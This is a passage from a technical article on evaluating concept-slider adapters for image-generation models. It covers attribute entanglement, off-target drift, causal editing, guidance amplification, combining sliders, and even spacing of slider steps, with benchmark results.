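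The error is worse when CLIP confuses two attributes than when it misses one. For example, if similarity to "old person" rises by 3 when a face ages twenty years and by 2 when it gains glasses, a slider that adds glasses and ten years would raise the similarity by about 3.5, more than twenty years of aging alone would. A probed model with the same encoder might also treat the glasses as a sign of age. Its response would then look like a strong reaction to old age, and the result would be wrong even for that single model.

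How often this happens is unknown, but the conditions for it are common. *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes CLIP as a widely adopted image encoder for large vision-language models. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) studies why such models miss fine differences, using image pairs that CLIP fails to separate. The models probably miss only some of the differences that CLIP misses, because CLIP's image vectors retain a lot of detail.

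LPIPS and DINOv2 don't depend on CLIP, so the turned head would probably change either score, though the score wouldn't show what had changed. One check is to look for neighbouring pictures that are close in CLIP's embedding but far apart in DINOv2's, and have people describe what changed. Measured sliders also need an independent check, because Chen and colleagues train and score them with the same formulas. A white cupboard that raises the lighting measurement in training would also raise it in scoring.

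## Whether a slider changes only one attribute

A researcher who calls a slider "isolated" or "disentangled" may mean any of these:

- The slider's direction is at right angles to the directions of other sliders, in the model's weights or in the output of some layer.
- In the images, the target attribute varies while every other measured attribute stays the same.
- People who look at the images see a single change.

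Even when two sliders' directions are at right angles, a classifier may detect off-target changes and a viewer may see them. Suppose one layer of a generator outputs two numbers, and a smile slider adds 1 to the first while an age slider adds 1 to the second. Their directions are at right angles, but if a later layer draws creases around the eyes in proportion to the sum of the two numbers, both sliders add the same creases. A classifier that detects creases would record an off-target change for the smile slider, while a viewer would probably just see a broader smile. Viewers can also see changes that the measurements don't show. For example, a slider that only brightens a picture may seem to change the time of day and the person's complexion as well.

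If the portrait experiment tests a classifier, the other attributes in the images have to stay the same. If people rate the portraits, it also matters what they notice.

### Right angles inside the model

A cosine near zero between two sliders' weight corrections doesn't show that they control different attributes, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. According to *Mostly Reading* (2026), which examines LoRAs that each store one document for a language model, if two adapters receive identical training signals but start from different random values of A, the expected cosine between their weight corrections is about the rank divided by the number of inputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, two rank-4 age sliders trained this way would have a cosine of about 0.004.

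Overlap is more informative when compared with chance. In *LILAC* (2026), separately trained LoRAs for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the 0.020 for random adapters of the same size. Overlap can also vary with depth. *LiON-LoRA* (2025) reports that the outputs of adapters for camera movement in video had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 in the network's early blocks and were noticeably more correlated in the deeper ones.

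Even keeping the outputs of LoRAs exactly perpendicular may not separate their meanings. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining LoRAs, such as one for an object and one for a style, that keeps their outputs strictly perpendicular. The method removed direct interference between the adapters but did not produce the separation of meaning that earlier work had led researchers to expect.

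*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, finding that the average accuracy of merged LoRAs dropped significantly when their corrections were less perpendicular. But accuracy measures whether each adapter still performs its own task after merging, and a slider can change its target attribute perfectly while also changing something else.

### Race and gender in the age test

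Gandikota and colleagues measured isolation in the images themselves by counting how often race or gender changed in their age tests. They report rates of 0.10 for the full slider, 0.36 without preservation prompts and 0.19 without the low-rank limit. They label these as percentages, but the figures must be fractions, since 0.10 percent of the 2,500 images would be 2.5 images. The full slider therefore changed race or gender in 250 images.

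The full slider also had the largest rise in CLIP score, so a weaker edit can't explain its lower rate. But this result covers only one attribute at one positive strength.

Gandikota and colleagues don't report whether people or a classifier judged race and gender. A classifier may be less reliable on old faces. If it misread the gender of 4 percent of the faces once they looked eighty, as many as 100 of the 250 recorded changes would be scoring errors.

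The count also leaves out the direction of the changes. Suppose half of the 2,500 people start as women and all 250 changes turn women into men. The share of women then falls from 50 to 40 percent. If half the changes go in each direction, the share stays at 50 percent. The score is 0.10 in both cases. A slider would score 0 if it made every face slightly more masculine without changing the gender anyone would assign.

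A slider may change other attributes more at higher strengths. In *FouRA*, Borse, Kadambi and colleagues (2024) trained an age LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same preservation method, and at high strengths it still changed the subject's gender. Their example pictures, which compare ordinary LoRA with their own adapter, show that this can happen but not how often.

### Attributes missing from the list

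The ablation checks whether the age slider changes race or gender, which are the attributes the standard preservation prompts are meant to protect. Those prompts don't protect attributes they leave out, such as glasses or a hat.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, raising the age slider from *Concept Sliders* with the prompt "A close-up of a man on the street" put a hat on the man. One picture doesn't show how common such additions are. But however common added hats were, the score would stay at 0.10, because a hat changes neither race nor gender.

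Zhu and colleagues also measured what they call entanglement, which is how often moving one slider changed the classifier scores for other attributes. They tested sliders for age, anger, smiling, surprise and sadness. The rate was 27.22 percent for Concept Sliders, 24.31 percent for Prompt Sliders and 14.04 percent for their own CompSlider.

The gap is large, but the percentages depend on how large a change must be to count, because a classifier's score rarely stays exactly the same between two pictures. Some changes are desirable, since a person who starts to smile should look less sad. The methods also use different base models, which may differ in how strongly they associate age with emotion. The five attributes don't include hats, so the percentages don't directly measure whether a slider adds one.

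CompSlider is a separate 277-million-parameter network, not a LoRA, that takes slider values and a prompt and outputs a vector that steers the image generator. Zhu and colleagues trained it on about 3 million images, using attribute classifiers to supply the slider values. They also trained it on random combinations of values so that it would not depend on the combinations common in photographs. To encourage CompSlider to keep the attributes distinct, they used a second network to recover the differences between slider values from the output vectors. Another loss kept the vectors similar when the slider values were close.

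The table below shows results from testing what each loss contributed. The last column gives how often a face-recognition model classified images from one prompt as the same person.

| Training | Entanglement | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion loss | 36.68% | 63.21% |
| With the loss for distinct attributes | 19.87% | 49.29% |
| With the loss for similar vectors as well | 14.04% | 90.95% |

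The loss for distinct attributes nearly halved the entanglement between attributes such as age and emotion, but it made the faces less recognizable as the same person because it did not protect identity. In a portrait experiment, such a change in identity could affect the trustworthiness score as much as adding a pair of glasses.

### Filtering the images afterwards

Another option is to accept that sliders have side effects and discard the bad images. *VIBE* did this when making training pairs with sliders for surprise, age, chubbiness and muscularity. Its prompts had a neutral starting point, such as a man of medium build, and a detector checked that each image contained exactly one person. An age and gender estimator then enforced limits on changes in gender and age. Filtering left 195,525 training examples. That number doesn't show how often the sliders had side effects, but the researchers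 considered them common enough to build checks for them.

A filter is easier to extend than a list of preservation prompts. A researcher who notices hats appearing in the images can add a hat detector and check the existing images without retraining the slider. But like the prompts, a filter covers only the attributes someone thought to check, and it depends on the accuracy of its estimators.

Filtering also changes which faces remain. A slider can probably flip the apparent gender of an androgynous face more easily than that of a strongly masculine or feminine one. If so, the filter would remove androgynous faces more often, and the remaining images would no longer represent the faces the generator first produced.

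### Off-target change in chest X-rays

Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured off-target change in medical images against a longer list. The benchmark, CIB-Med-1, tests diffusion editors steered by a classifier or by text. Its numbers can't be applied to LoRA sliders, which it doesn't test, but slider researchers could copy its design.

Each editor starts from 240 real chest X-rays and makes 20 successive edits that should increase pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. It repeats this with five random seeds per X-ray. A fixed classifier scores effusion and 14 other findings, including edema (fluid in the lung tissue), an enlarged heart, fractures and medical devices. The drift in finding k is the average distance between its score and its starting value:

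Dₖ = (1/20) · Σₜ |vₖ(xₜ) − vₖ(x₀)|

Here x₀ is the original X-ray, xₜ is the image after edit t, and vₖ is the classifier's score for finding k. Zhou reports the median and 90th percentile of the drift across the 14 findings; the 90th percentile reflects the worst-affected ones. The target trend in the table below is the rank correlation between the number of edits and the effusion score.

| Editor | Target trend | Median drift | 90th-percentile drift |
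|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance toward effusion only | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Text prompt | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| Written instruction (InstructPix2Pix) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Classifier guidance with limits on the other findings | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The last editor follows the gradient that increases the effusion score. Whenever another finding's score drifts from its starting value, the editor also pushes it back. The push is stronger for findings already present in the X-ray and for those that vary widely among similar X-rays. This cut the median drift by 57 percent and left the target trend almost unchanged.

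But a rank correlation measures only the order of the images, not the size of the change. An editor that increased effusion half as much while keeping the images in the same order would have the same correlation and probably less drift. Zhou found that tighter limits eventually slowed the rise in the effusion score, so part of the reduction in drift may come from smaller edits.

The scale of the drift values is also unclear. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so drift as defined can't exceed 1, but two values in the table do. It is therefore safer to compare drift between editors than to interpret the values on their own.

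A more serious limitation is that the same classifier steers the editing and scores the result. An editor designed to keep 14 scores constant will do well on a test of whether those scores stayed constant. Zhou therefore asked two radiology trainees to put 30 edited sequences from each editor in order of severity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement with the intended order was 0.61 for the editor with limits and 0.47 for the one without, though the confidence intervals overlap. The trainees judged the progression of effusion but not whether the heart or lung tissue had changed, so the lower drift has not been independently confirmed. The classifier could also miss a distorted rib, because it has no label for one.

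The pattern of the drift is more useful for slider research than its size. Findings that were more strongly associated with effusion in the real X-rays drifted more. Edema, lung opacity and collapsed lung tissue had the strongest associations. Fractures had almost no association with effusion and could be held fixed with little loss.

Zhou reproduced the pattern in an artificial test in which the cause was known. The effusion score there was

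score = effusion + ρ · infection

where ρ sets how far the classifier confuses the two. Suppose the editor can change both factors directly and takes the steepest route to a higher score. At ρ = 0 it adds only effusion. At ρ = 0.5 it raises the score by 1 by adding 0.8 of effusion and 0.4 of infection. When Zhou increased ρ, the editor without limits did raise infection more and more.

Zhou also removed findings from the list of limits one at a time. The median drift rose by 0.17 without the limit on edema, by 0.14 without the limit on lung opacity, by 0.07 without the limit on an enlarged heart and by 0.01 without the limit on fractures. A median of 14 values barely moves when only one grows, so removing the limit on edema must have let several other findings drift too. Listing an attribute may therefore partly protect others that usually accompany it.

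An age slider trained on opposed prompts probably also changes other attributes that its generator associates with age. Before training, a researcher could generate a few hundred pictures from each prompt and count glasses, hats, smiles and dark backgrounds. The attributes whose counts differ most between the two prompts would be the first candidates for the preservation list.

### When attributes should change together

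A slider should not always keep every other attribute fixed. An age slider that left hair color unchanged would give eighty-year-olds the hair color they had at twenty, and many people would call that a failure. Zhou answers this objection by distinguishing simulation, which reproduces how findings occur together in patients, from control, which changes one finding and holds the others fixed. An editor that adds realistic edema along with effusion may be a good simulator, but it fails at control.

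An age slider cannot hold wrinkles, grey hair and sagging skin all fixed, because a portrait shows age only through visible signs like these. They are better treated as parts of the target attribute than as side effects, and the researcher has to decide in advance which ones to include.

The objection doesn't apply to every association, though. People do not usually change sex as they grow old, and women outnumber men among the very old. An age slider that also turns people into men therefore reflects the generator's tendencies rather than how people age.

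*Causal-Adapter* (2026) describes a way to build such decisions into an editor. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. In the experiments on faces, the attributes are age, gender, beard and baldness. A change in age can affect baldness, but a change in baldness leaves age alone. Each dependent attribute has its own equation:

yᵢ = fᵢ(parents of yᵢ) + uᵢ

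The parents are the attributes that influence yᵢ, fᵢ is a trained function, and uᵢ is the part of yᵢ that they don't explain for this particular person. If f predicts a baldness of 0.2 for a man of thirty and the man in the photograph has 0.1, his u is −0.1. If f predicts 0.6 for a man of seventy, adding his u gives the aged portrait a baldness of 0.5. He loses hair as he ages but still has more than the average man of seventy.

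The direction of influence between two attributes matters as much as their association. Gender affects whether a person has a beard, but not the reverse, so adding a beard to a picture of a woman should give a woman with a beard. The simplest version of the adapter also made her face masculine. Tying each attribute to its own text embedding during training, and pushing the embeddings apart, largely removed this side effect. A causal editor must therefore also hold fixed everything that the edited attribute does not influence.

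The method's value is easiest to see when the correct result is known from physics. One dataset contains images of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. Moving the light should move the shadow but not the pendulum. The table below gives the average errors after the light was moved.

| Causal graph | Error in pendulum angle | Error in shadow length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.235 |
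| One with an incorrect link | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.051 |

The incorrect graph still did better than no graph, but it doubled the error in the shadow's length compared with the correct one. For faces, nobody has a complete and agreed graph, so someone has to decide whether age influences weight, facial expression or whether a person wears glasses. A mistake there would be much harder to notice than a misplaced shadow.

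LoRA sliders don't use a graph, but the list of preservation prompts serves as a cruder way to specify which attributes may change with the target. For an age slider, including "grey hair" and "brown hair" in the list trains the slider to change age without changing hair color. If they are left out, hair color can change in whatever way the base model associates with age.

Whether a slider should change only one attribute depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how a classifier treats older people as they usually look should let hair and skin change together. To find out whether the classifier responds to wrinkles, the researcher needs a slider that adds wrinkles without changing the hair. A slider that greys the hair in only half of its sequences would make both questions hard to answer.

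### How guidance exaggerates unchanged attributes

Off-target change can also come from the guidance setting. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied generators that take a list of attributes, such as smiling, male and young, in place of a text prompt. Guidance strengthens the whole list at once:

p_guided(x | attributes) ∝ p(x) · p(attributes | x)^ω

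Suppose a user takes a picture of an old man and changes only "smiling" from no to yes. The list still contains "male" and "not young", so a larger ω strengthens those as well, and the man looks older as well as smiling. If two candidate pictures are equally good except that "not young" fits one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, the generator favors the older-looking face by a factor of 1.5 at ω = 1 and 3.4 at ω = 3.

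Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In one example, asking for a smile made the subject look older and added glasses. Glasses were not on the list of attributes, so they probably came with the older appearance.

Amplification exaggerates an attribute that is already in the image. If a slider makes a man look more masculine, he is still a man, so a count of gender changes, like the one in the *Concept Sliders* ablation, would not detect the amplification.

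Their remedy is to divide the attributes into groups and give each group its own weight:

guided prediction = ε̂(no attributes) + Σₘ ωₘ · (ε̂(group m) − ε̂(no attributes))

The attributes that should change get a large guidance weight, and the rest get a small one. In an experiment that edited the apparent sex of the patient in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance improved a classifier's recognition of the unedited attributes by 10.7 points. With separate weights, recognition of those attributes improved by 0.6 points, and recognition of the edited attribute improved by 7.6. In an experiment that edited smiles, recognition of smiles improved by 13.1 points, and recognition of gender fell by 1.5.

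These tests used small images, with faces only 64 pixels wide, and Xia and colleagues assumed that the chosen attributes were independent. The method also needs a separate input for each attribute. Stable Diffusion and FLUX instead take a text prompt that mixes all the attributes together, so slider users can't apply the method directly.

Guidance can still distort a slider's effect on those models. Suppose the adapter shifts the prediction with the prompt by D_prompt and the one without it by D_empty. At guidance s, the combined prediction shifts by

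D_empty + s · (D_prompt − D_empty)

Guidance does not change any part of the slider's effect that is the same with and without the prompt, but it multiplies any part that appears only with the prompt by the guidance scale, s. In an invented example, a slider raises age by 0.10 in both cases but raises masculinity by 0.02 only when the prompt is "doctor". At a guidance scale of 7, age still shifts by 0.10 but masculinity shifts by 0.14, so the side effect is larger than the intended change. The formula holds for any adapter that is active in both predictions. An experimenter can check for the problem by repeating some of the slider sequences at a lower guidance scale.

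### Several sliders at once

Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders on one picture, which gave them more control than a prompt could, since Stable Diffusion XL limits prompts to 77 tokens. Their evidence is a series of pictures with sliders added one at a time, and they report no loss of output quality. Any of the 1,225 pairs among 50 sliders could interact, but they did not measure whether each new slider changed only its own attribute, or whether the first slider's attribute was still visible after the fiftieth was added.

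Side effects too small to notice in one slider can add up when many sliders are used together. If each of 50 sliders makes a face look half a year older, the face will look 25 years older. If each half-year shift is randomly older or younger, the total shift is typically about three and a half years.

Sliders that each change only one attribute when used alone can also interfere with each other when combined. For example, a smile slider might raise a smile score from 2 to 6 on a young face, but only from 2 to 4 when an age slider has made the face old. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, here 2 points. Measuring it requires smile scores for the young and old faces, each with and without the smile slider.

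Zhu and colleagues found this kind of interaction between smile and age, and reported that it depended on the order of the sliders. Applying the smile slider first gave a closed smile, while applying the age slider first gave an open one. Order can matter if a user applies the sliders in turn, each starting from the previous result, but not if both corrections are added to the weights at once, because the sum is the same either way. Experimenters can avoid order effects by switching on all the sliders in the same run, at the same timestep.

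Other work suggests that combining sliders quickly becomes difficult. Chen and colleagues' measured sliders passed a strict test far less often in threes than in pairs. *LoRAtorio* (2025) describes performance falling rapidly when several LoRAs are active together. When Borse and colleagues combined hair and age sliders, high strengths distorted the subjects' faces. They also merged two style adapters and raised both strengths from 0.4 to 1.0, which lowered the images' score on a model that predicts human preferences from 33.4 to 30.3. Lower strengths are therefore a simple precaution, though they also make the edits smaller.

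Training can reduce interference too. According to *DyME* (2025), which combines LoRAs to erase several concepts at once, interference is worst between concepts with related meanings. It penalizes overlap both in the adapters' weights and in their effects on particular prompts. Zarei and colleagues similarly penalize overlap between the changes in velocity that different sliders produce. Such constraints can limit how faithfully an adapter represents its concept. *SeqLoRA* (2026) notes this problem in an earlier method that keeps adapters nearly perpendicular by freezing one of the two LoRA matrices.

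*LILAC* avoids interference by never activating two adapters in the same pass. That works for separate people in a scene, but an age slider and a smile slider have to act on the same face. CompSlider handles this case by training its 16 sliders together on many combinations, but adding another slider would probably require retraining.

Some combinations of attributes are hard to check. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) combines adapters for the visual characteristics of lung nodules, but tests at most two characteristics at a time. The training data had too few nodules with reliable labels for several characteristics, and many larger combinations are rare or medically impossible. Face sliders can produce a child with a grey beard as easily as an old man with one, but there are hardly any photographs of such a child to compare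 with the result.

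## Whether equal slider steps mean equal change

The portrait experiment uses slider values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Someone reading a graph of the classifier's score against those values may treat the gaps between them as equal, which is justified only for some kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so second place might be one second or one hour ahead of third. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the quantity.

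An ordinal slider is enough to find out whether the score falls as the face gets older. A researcher needs an interval slider, where equal steps mean equal change, to measure how steeply the score falls or how far along the change a label flips. An ordinary LoRA slider isn't guaranteed to be interval, and it isn't even ordinal if the attribute ever moves backwards as the slider value rises.

### Why equal strengths give unequal change

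Equal steps in the adapter strength α can give unequal change even if every layer of the generator is linear, because the layers act one after another. For example, if two layers each multiply their input by 1 + α, together they multiply it by (1 + α)², which is 1 at α = 0, 2.25 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 1. The multiplier increases by 1.25 over the first half of the range and by 1.75 over the second.

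Zarei and colleagues contrast scaling an adapter with blending two finished predictions, one for the edit and one for no change:

v = (1 − α) · v_edit + α · v_neutral

Here α runs from the full edit at 0 to no edit at 1. For a given noisy picture, equal changes in α give equal changes in the velocity v, but only within a single sampling step. Different values of α lead to different pictures after that step, so the next predictions start from different inputs and the paths can separate unevenly. On a score that combines evenness with the strength of the edit, a slider made this way got 0.669, slightly below the 0.679 of one that scales adapter weights, although the paper describes its transitions as smooth almost by construction.

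Training often does little to correct the unevenness. Gandikota and colleagues' objective fits the adapter at one strength, and strength 0 needs no training because it switches the adapter off. The objective does not constrain how the picture changes between those two strengths. Suppose that at strength α the change in the picture is α on one slider and α⁴ on another. Both start at 0 and end at 1, but at α = 0.5 the first has made half of the change and the second only 6 percent. *ControlLight* (2026), which describes an adapter for brightening dark photographs, also criticizes *Concept Sliders* for assuming linear control without enforcing it.

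### How a threshold can be misread

*UniSlider* names three faults: dead zones, where moving the slider barely changes the picture; jumps, where a short stretch of the slider changes it a lot; and reversals, where moving forward partly undoes the edit. A slider can also saturate, so that beyond some strength the attribute stops increasing and any further change to the picture is damage.

Suppose that an age slider produces the perceptual distances below, measured from the first portrait and divided by the distance to the last.

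| Slider value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from first portrait | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Adapter strength after remapping | 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Distance after remapping | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first half of the slider produces 5 percent of the visible change, and the next quarter produces 65 percent. The researcher generates extra portraits between 0.5 and 0.75 and finds that the classifier's label switches from "trustworthy" to "untrustworthy" at 0.6, which is two-fifths of the way through that interval. If the distance rises in a straight line there, it is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.31 at the switch, so the label survives about 31 percent of the visible change, rather than the 60 percent that the slider setting suggests.

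The shape of the response can mislead too. If a classifier's score fell in exact proportion to the distance, the scores would be 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0. The slider's uneven steps alone would make a graph of these scores against slider value look as if the classifier barely responded to age up to a point and then responded sharply.

Remapping the slider can even out the spacing without retraining. The researcher uses the distance curve to find the adapter strengths that give distances of 0.25, 0.50, and so on, then assigns evenly spaced slider values to those strengths, as in the last two rows of the table. After remapping, the label flips at a slider value of 0.31. The strengths are estimates, because nobody has measured the curve between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75. If all the change in that range happens at 0.58, the remapped portraits will still be uneven, so the researcher has to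 generate them and measure the distances again.

This procedure fails if the distance falls at some point as the strength rises. Suppose the distances had been 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1. A distance of 0.5 would then occur at three strengths, about 0.42, 0.63 and 0.79, and the curve gives no way to choose among them. One could skip the backward stretch by going straight from strength 0.5 to 0.83, where the distance returns to 0.6. But two pictures can be equally far from the first portrait and still look unlike each other, so the skip may create a new jump. Remapping only changes how much of the slider each range of strengths takes up, so it can't put the pictures in the right order.

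### Finding the useful range

The remapping procedure in *FreeSliders* was designed for sliders used in generation, and works with trained sliders as well as training-free ones. It has two stages. The first looks for saturation by computing a ratio at strengths 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

r = CLIP similarity to the target description / LPIPS distance from the unedited picture

Dividing by the LPIPS distance penalizes damage that CLIP similarity alone can miss. The procedure takes the largest strength at which r is still above a reference value, 1 by default, as the end of the slider, then does the same for negative strengths. The reference value is adjustable because some edits, such as turning a person into a demon, have to change most of the picture. The appropriate value also depends on how the two measures are scaled, so 1 has no special meaning.

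The second stage fits a smooth rising curve to CLIP similarity as a function of strength, then inverts the curve so that equal slider steps give equal steps in similarity. For each attribute, the procedure generates 390 pictures, 30 at each of 13 strengths. This takes 31 minutes, longer than the 22 minutes it took to train a slider in the same tests.

With this procedure, the overall score of Gandikota and colleagues' sliders rose from 2.26 to 3.11. Almost all of the gain came from range, which grew from 1.60 to 2.54, while smoothness improved by only about 0.01. The procedure therefore helped mainly by finding better end points than the default −3 and 3. This did not work for every attribute. For lipstick, the range of the trained slider fell from 1.22 to 0.11.

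Fitting one curve per attribute can also hide jumps in individual slider sequences. If 30 portraits each change abruptly, at points scattered evenly along the slider, their average is a straight line and the procedure would correct nothing. An experimenter should check the curves of individual sequences before relying on their mean.

### Training the middle of the slider

The alternative is to train at intermediate strengths, which is easiest when the correct intermediate result is known. *ControlLight* does this for brightness, using a separate target image for each of the strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Chen and colleagues need no target images, because their measured loss already trains the slider to produce half the change in brightness at half strength.

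In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei and colleagues require each intermediate result to lie halfway between its neighbours, because an instruction such as "make her hair curly" comes with no formula or ready set of half-curled pictures. They keep the objective of their earlier *SliderEdit*, in which the adapter learns to cancel an instruction at strength 1, and add three penalties for unevenness. Two of these penalties use random strengths α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1, along with their midpoint αₘ.

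The velocity penalty is

‖v(αₘ) − ½ · (v(α₁) + v(α₂))‖²

If one component of the velocity is 1 at strength 0.2 and 7 at strength 0.8, it should be the average, 4, at strength 0.5. If it is 6.5 instead, the penalty is 2.5² = 6.25. Training treats the average as a fixed target, so the penalty adjusts the prediction at 0.5 but not the ones at 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for many random pairs of strengths pushes the whole curve toward a straight line.

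Even steps in velocity can still produce a visible jump, as the blending method shows. The semantic penalty therefore has the same form but uses DINOv2 features F in place of velocities:

‖F(αₘ) − ½ · (F(α₁) + F(α₂))‖²

To compute F, the method estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one in a single step, decodes it into pixels and feeds it to DINOv2.

The spectral penalty discourages adapters from behaving like switches. It is the average over layers of σ_max(αBA)², where σ_max(αBA) is the largest factor by which the correction αBA can stretch any input. Zarei and colleagues found that training the original adapters for longer made them better at cancelling the edit but also increased this factor, so a small change in α could have a large effect. They had previously stopped training early to limit this, which also limited the strength of the edit.

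A fourth penalty applies only when one prompt has several sliders. It is the absolute cosine between δ_a and δ_b, the changes in velocity caused by sliders a and b, or |δ_a · δ_b| / (‖δ_a‖ ‖δ_b‖). It discourages one slider from duplicating another's effect and is unrelated to even spacing.

### SlideBench

To test these penalties, Zarei and colleagues built SlideBench, which has 285 samples across seven categories of edit. The categories are divided into 57 subcategories, such as time of day, crowd density and smile intensity, with five samples each. Each sample has a generated source picture and an instruction to change it to the other end of the range, for example from a village street at golden hour to the same street at midnight. Every method produces eight evenly spaced images per sample.

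Monotonic progression is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the later image shows the edit more strongly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge each pair in random order, and a tie counts as a failure. Continuity measures evenness from the distances d between neighbouring images:

continuity = e · exp(−standard deviation of d)

The edit strength e, which a multimodal model rates from 0 to 1, prevents a slider that does nothing from getting a perfect score. The published value is an average over four distance measures: LPIPS, CLIP, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and DINOv2. The overall score is the mean of progression and continuity.

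| Method | How it varies the strength | Progression | Continuity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSteer | Blends text embeddings | 0.505 | 0.635 | 0.569 |
| SDEdit | Changes the amount of added noise | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.609 |
| SliderEdit | Scales an adapter | 0.622 | 0.679 | 0.651 |
| Explicit guidance | Blends predictions | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | Takes strength as an input, trained on morphed images | 0.703 | 0.652 | 0.677 |
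| VeloEdit | Adjusts velocities, no training | 0.697 | 0.673 | 0.685 |
| SliderEdit, retrained on FLUX.2-Klein | Scales an adapter | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.721 |
| SliderEdit++ | Scales an adapter trained with the penalties | 0.785 | 0.839 | 0.812 |

The headline gain of 18.5 percent is over VeloEdit. The gain is 12.6 percent over SliderEdit retrained on the same editing model, which is the fairer test of the penalties. Each evenness penalty helped when added alone, and the semantic penalty helped most, raising the overall score from 0.721 to 0.785.

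The continuity score multiplies evenness by edit strength, so a method can raise its score by making stronger edits. A perfectly even slider with an edit strength of 0.7 scores 0.7. The progression score is easier to interpret. In about 22 percent of neighbouring pairs, or 1.5 of the seven steps in a typical sequence, the judges didn't find the later image stronger, even with the best method. Some of these steps will be too small for the judges to see and some will be real reversals, and the score doesn't separate them.

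### Training on perceptual distance

*UniSlider* puts the desired spacing directly into the training loss. Its adapter works on an image editor and is off at the full edit: W(s) = W₀ + (1 − s) · BA, where s is the strength of the edit. The editor's ordinary output is therefore kept exactly at s = 1. Write x₀ for the original photograph, x₁ for the full edit, xₛ for the image at strength s, and D for DreamSim distance. The loss is

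(D(x₀, xₛ) − s · D(x₀, x₁))² + (D(xₛ, x₁) − (1 − s) · D(x₀, x₁))²

If the full edit is at a distance of 0.40 from the photograph, the image at s = 0.25 should be 0.10 from the photograph and 0.30 from the full edit. The second requirement is needed because a change of the right size, such as a color cast over the whole picture, could meet the first without bringing the image closer to the full edit.

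Computing these distances requires a finished image, so every training step must run the generator from start to finish. The method therefore uses FLUX.2-Klein, an editor that needs only four denoising steps. Training uses 300 photographs with written instructions, needs no examples of half-finished edits, and takes about two hours on one GPU.

The adapter alone doesn't reach even spacing. When the researchers trained it on one or a few examples, the distance curve was nearly straight, but it became more uneven as they added examples, and did so later for adapters of higher rank. A small adapter apparently can't hold an even path for every combination of photograph and instruction. They therefore added a remapping step, called adaptive sampling, which runs separately for each edit:

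1. Generate the image at s = 0.5 and measure its distance from the original, as a fraction of the distance to the full edit.
2. Find the two neighbouring images with the largest gap in this fraction.
3. Fit a rising curve through all the measurements, use it to estimate the strength halfway across that gap, and generate an image there.
4. Repeat until the budget, usually 11 images, is used up.

In the worked example, the image at strength 0.5 has a distance of 0.05, so the largest gap is between that image and the full edit. If straight lines replace the fitted curve, the halfway distance of 0.525 falls at strength 0.75. The measured distance there is 0.70, so the largest gap is now between 0.05 and 0.70, and the next image goes at strength 0.625. The procedure places new images inside the jump rather than in the dead zone. It adds only 2 percent to the time needed for 11 images and leaves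 out images that would look almost the same as one already in the sequence.

### The 300-edit benchmark

The benchmark in *UniSlider* has 300 photographs with editing instructions: 100 for global changes such as style, 100 for attributes of one object or person, and 100 for changes to the content of the scene. In the table below, edit success is a vision-language model's probability that the full edit carries out the instruction. Reversals are the share of steps at which that probability falls noticeably. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the DreamSim distances between neighbouring images divided by their mean, so a perfectly even slider scores 0. The last two columns give each method's win rate, estimated with a statistical model of paired comparisons from a study in which 25 people compared 881 pairs of sliders.

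| Method | Edit success | Reversals | Unevenness | Better overall | More even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontinuous Kontext | 0.430 | 0.047 | 1.153 | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| Diffusion Steering | 0.710 | 0.094 | 1.045 | 61.4% | 43.9% |
| FlowSlider | 0.322 | 0.067 | 0.675 | 14.1% | 27.0% |
| VeloEdit | 0.470 | 0.072 | 0.996 | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| SliderEdit | 0.440 | 0.047 | 1.199 | 42.2% | 35.6% |
| SliderEdit, retrained on FLUX.2-Klein | 0.794 | 0.043 | 1.155 | – | – |
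| Firefly Tune (Adobe's commercial slider) | 0.669 | 0.030 | 1.377 | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| UniSlider | 0.799 | 0.046 | 0.652 | 82.7% | 82.6% |

For comparison, the worked example with the dead zone and jump has an unevenness of about 1.0. The benchmark uses 11 images instead of five, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the example doesn't exaggerate how existing sliders behave. UniSlider's 0.652 is also far from 0.

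Evenness shouldn't be read alone. Measured by DreamSim, FlowSlider's steps are nearly as even as UniSlider's, but FlowSlider carries out far fewer of the edits, and people rated it the least even of all. Firefly Tune has the fewest reversals but the most uneven steps. In one example, the score for added snow stays near 0 for most of the range, which leaves little to reverse, and then jumps to 1.

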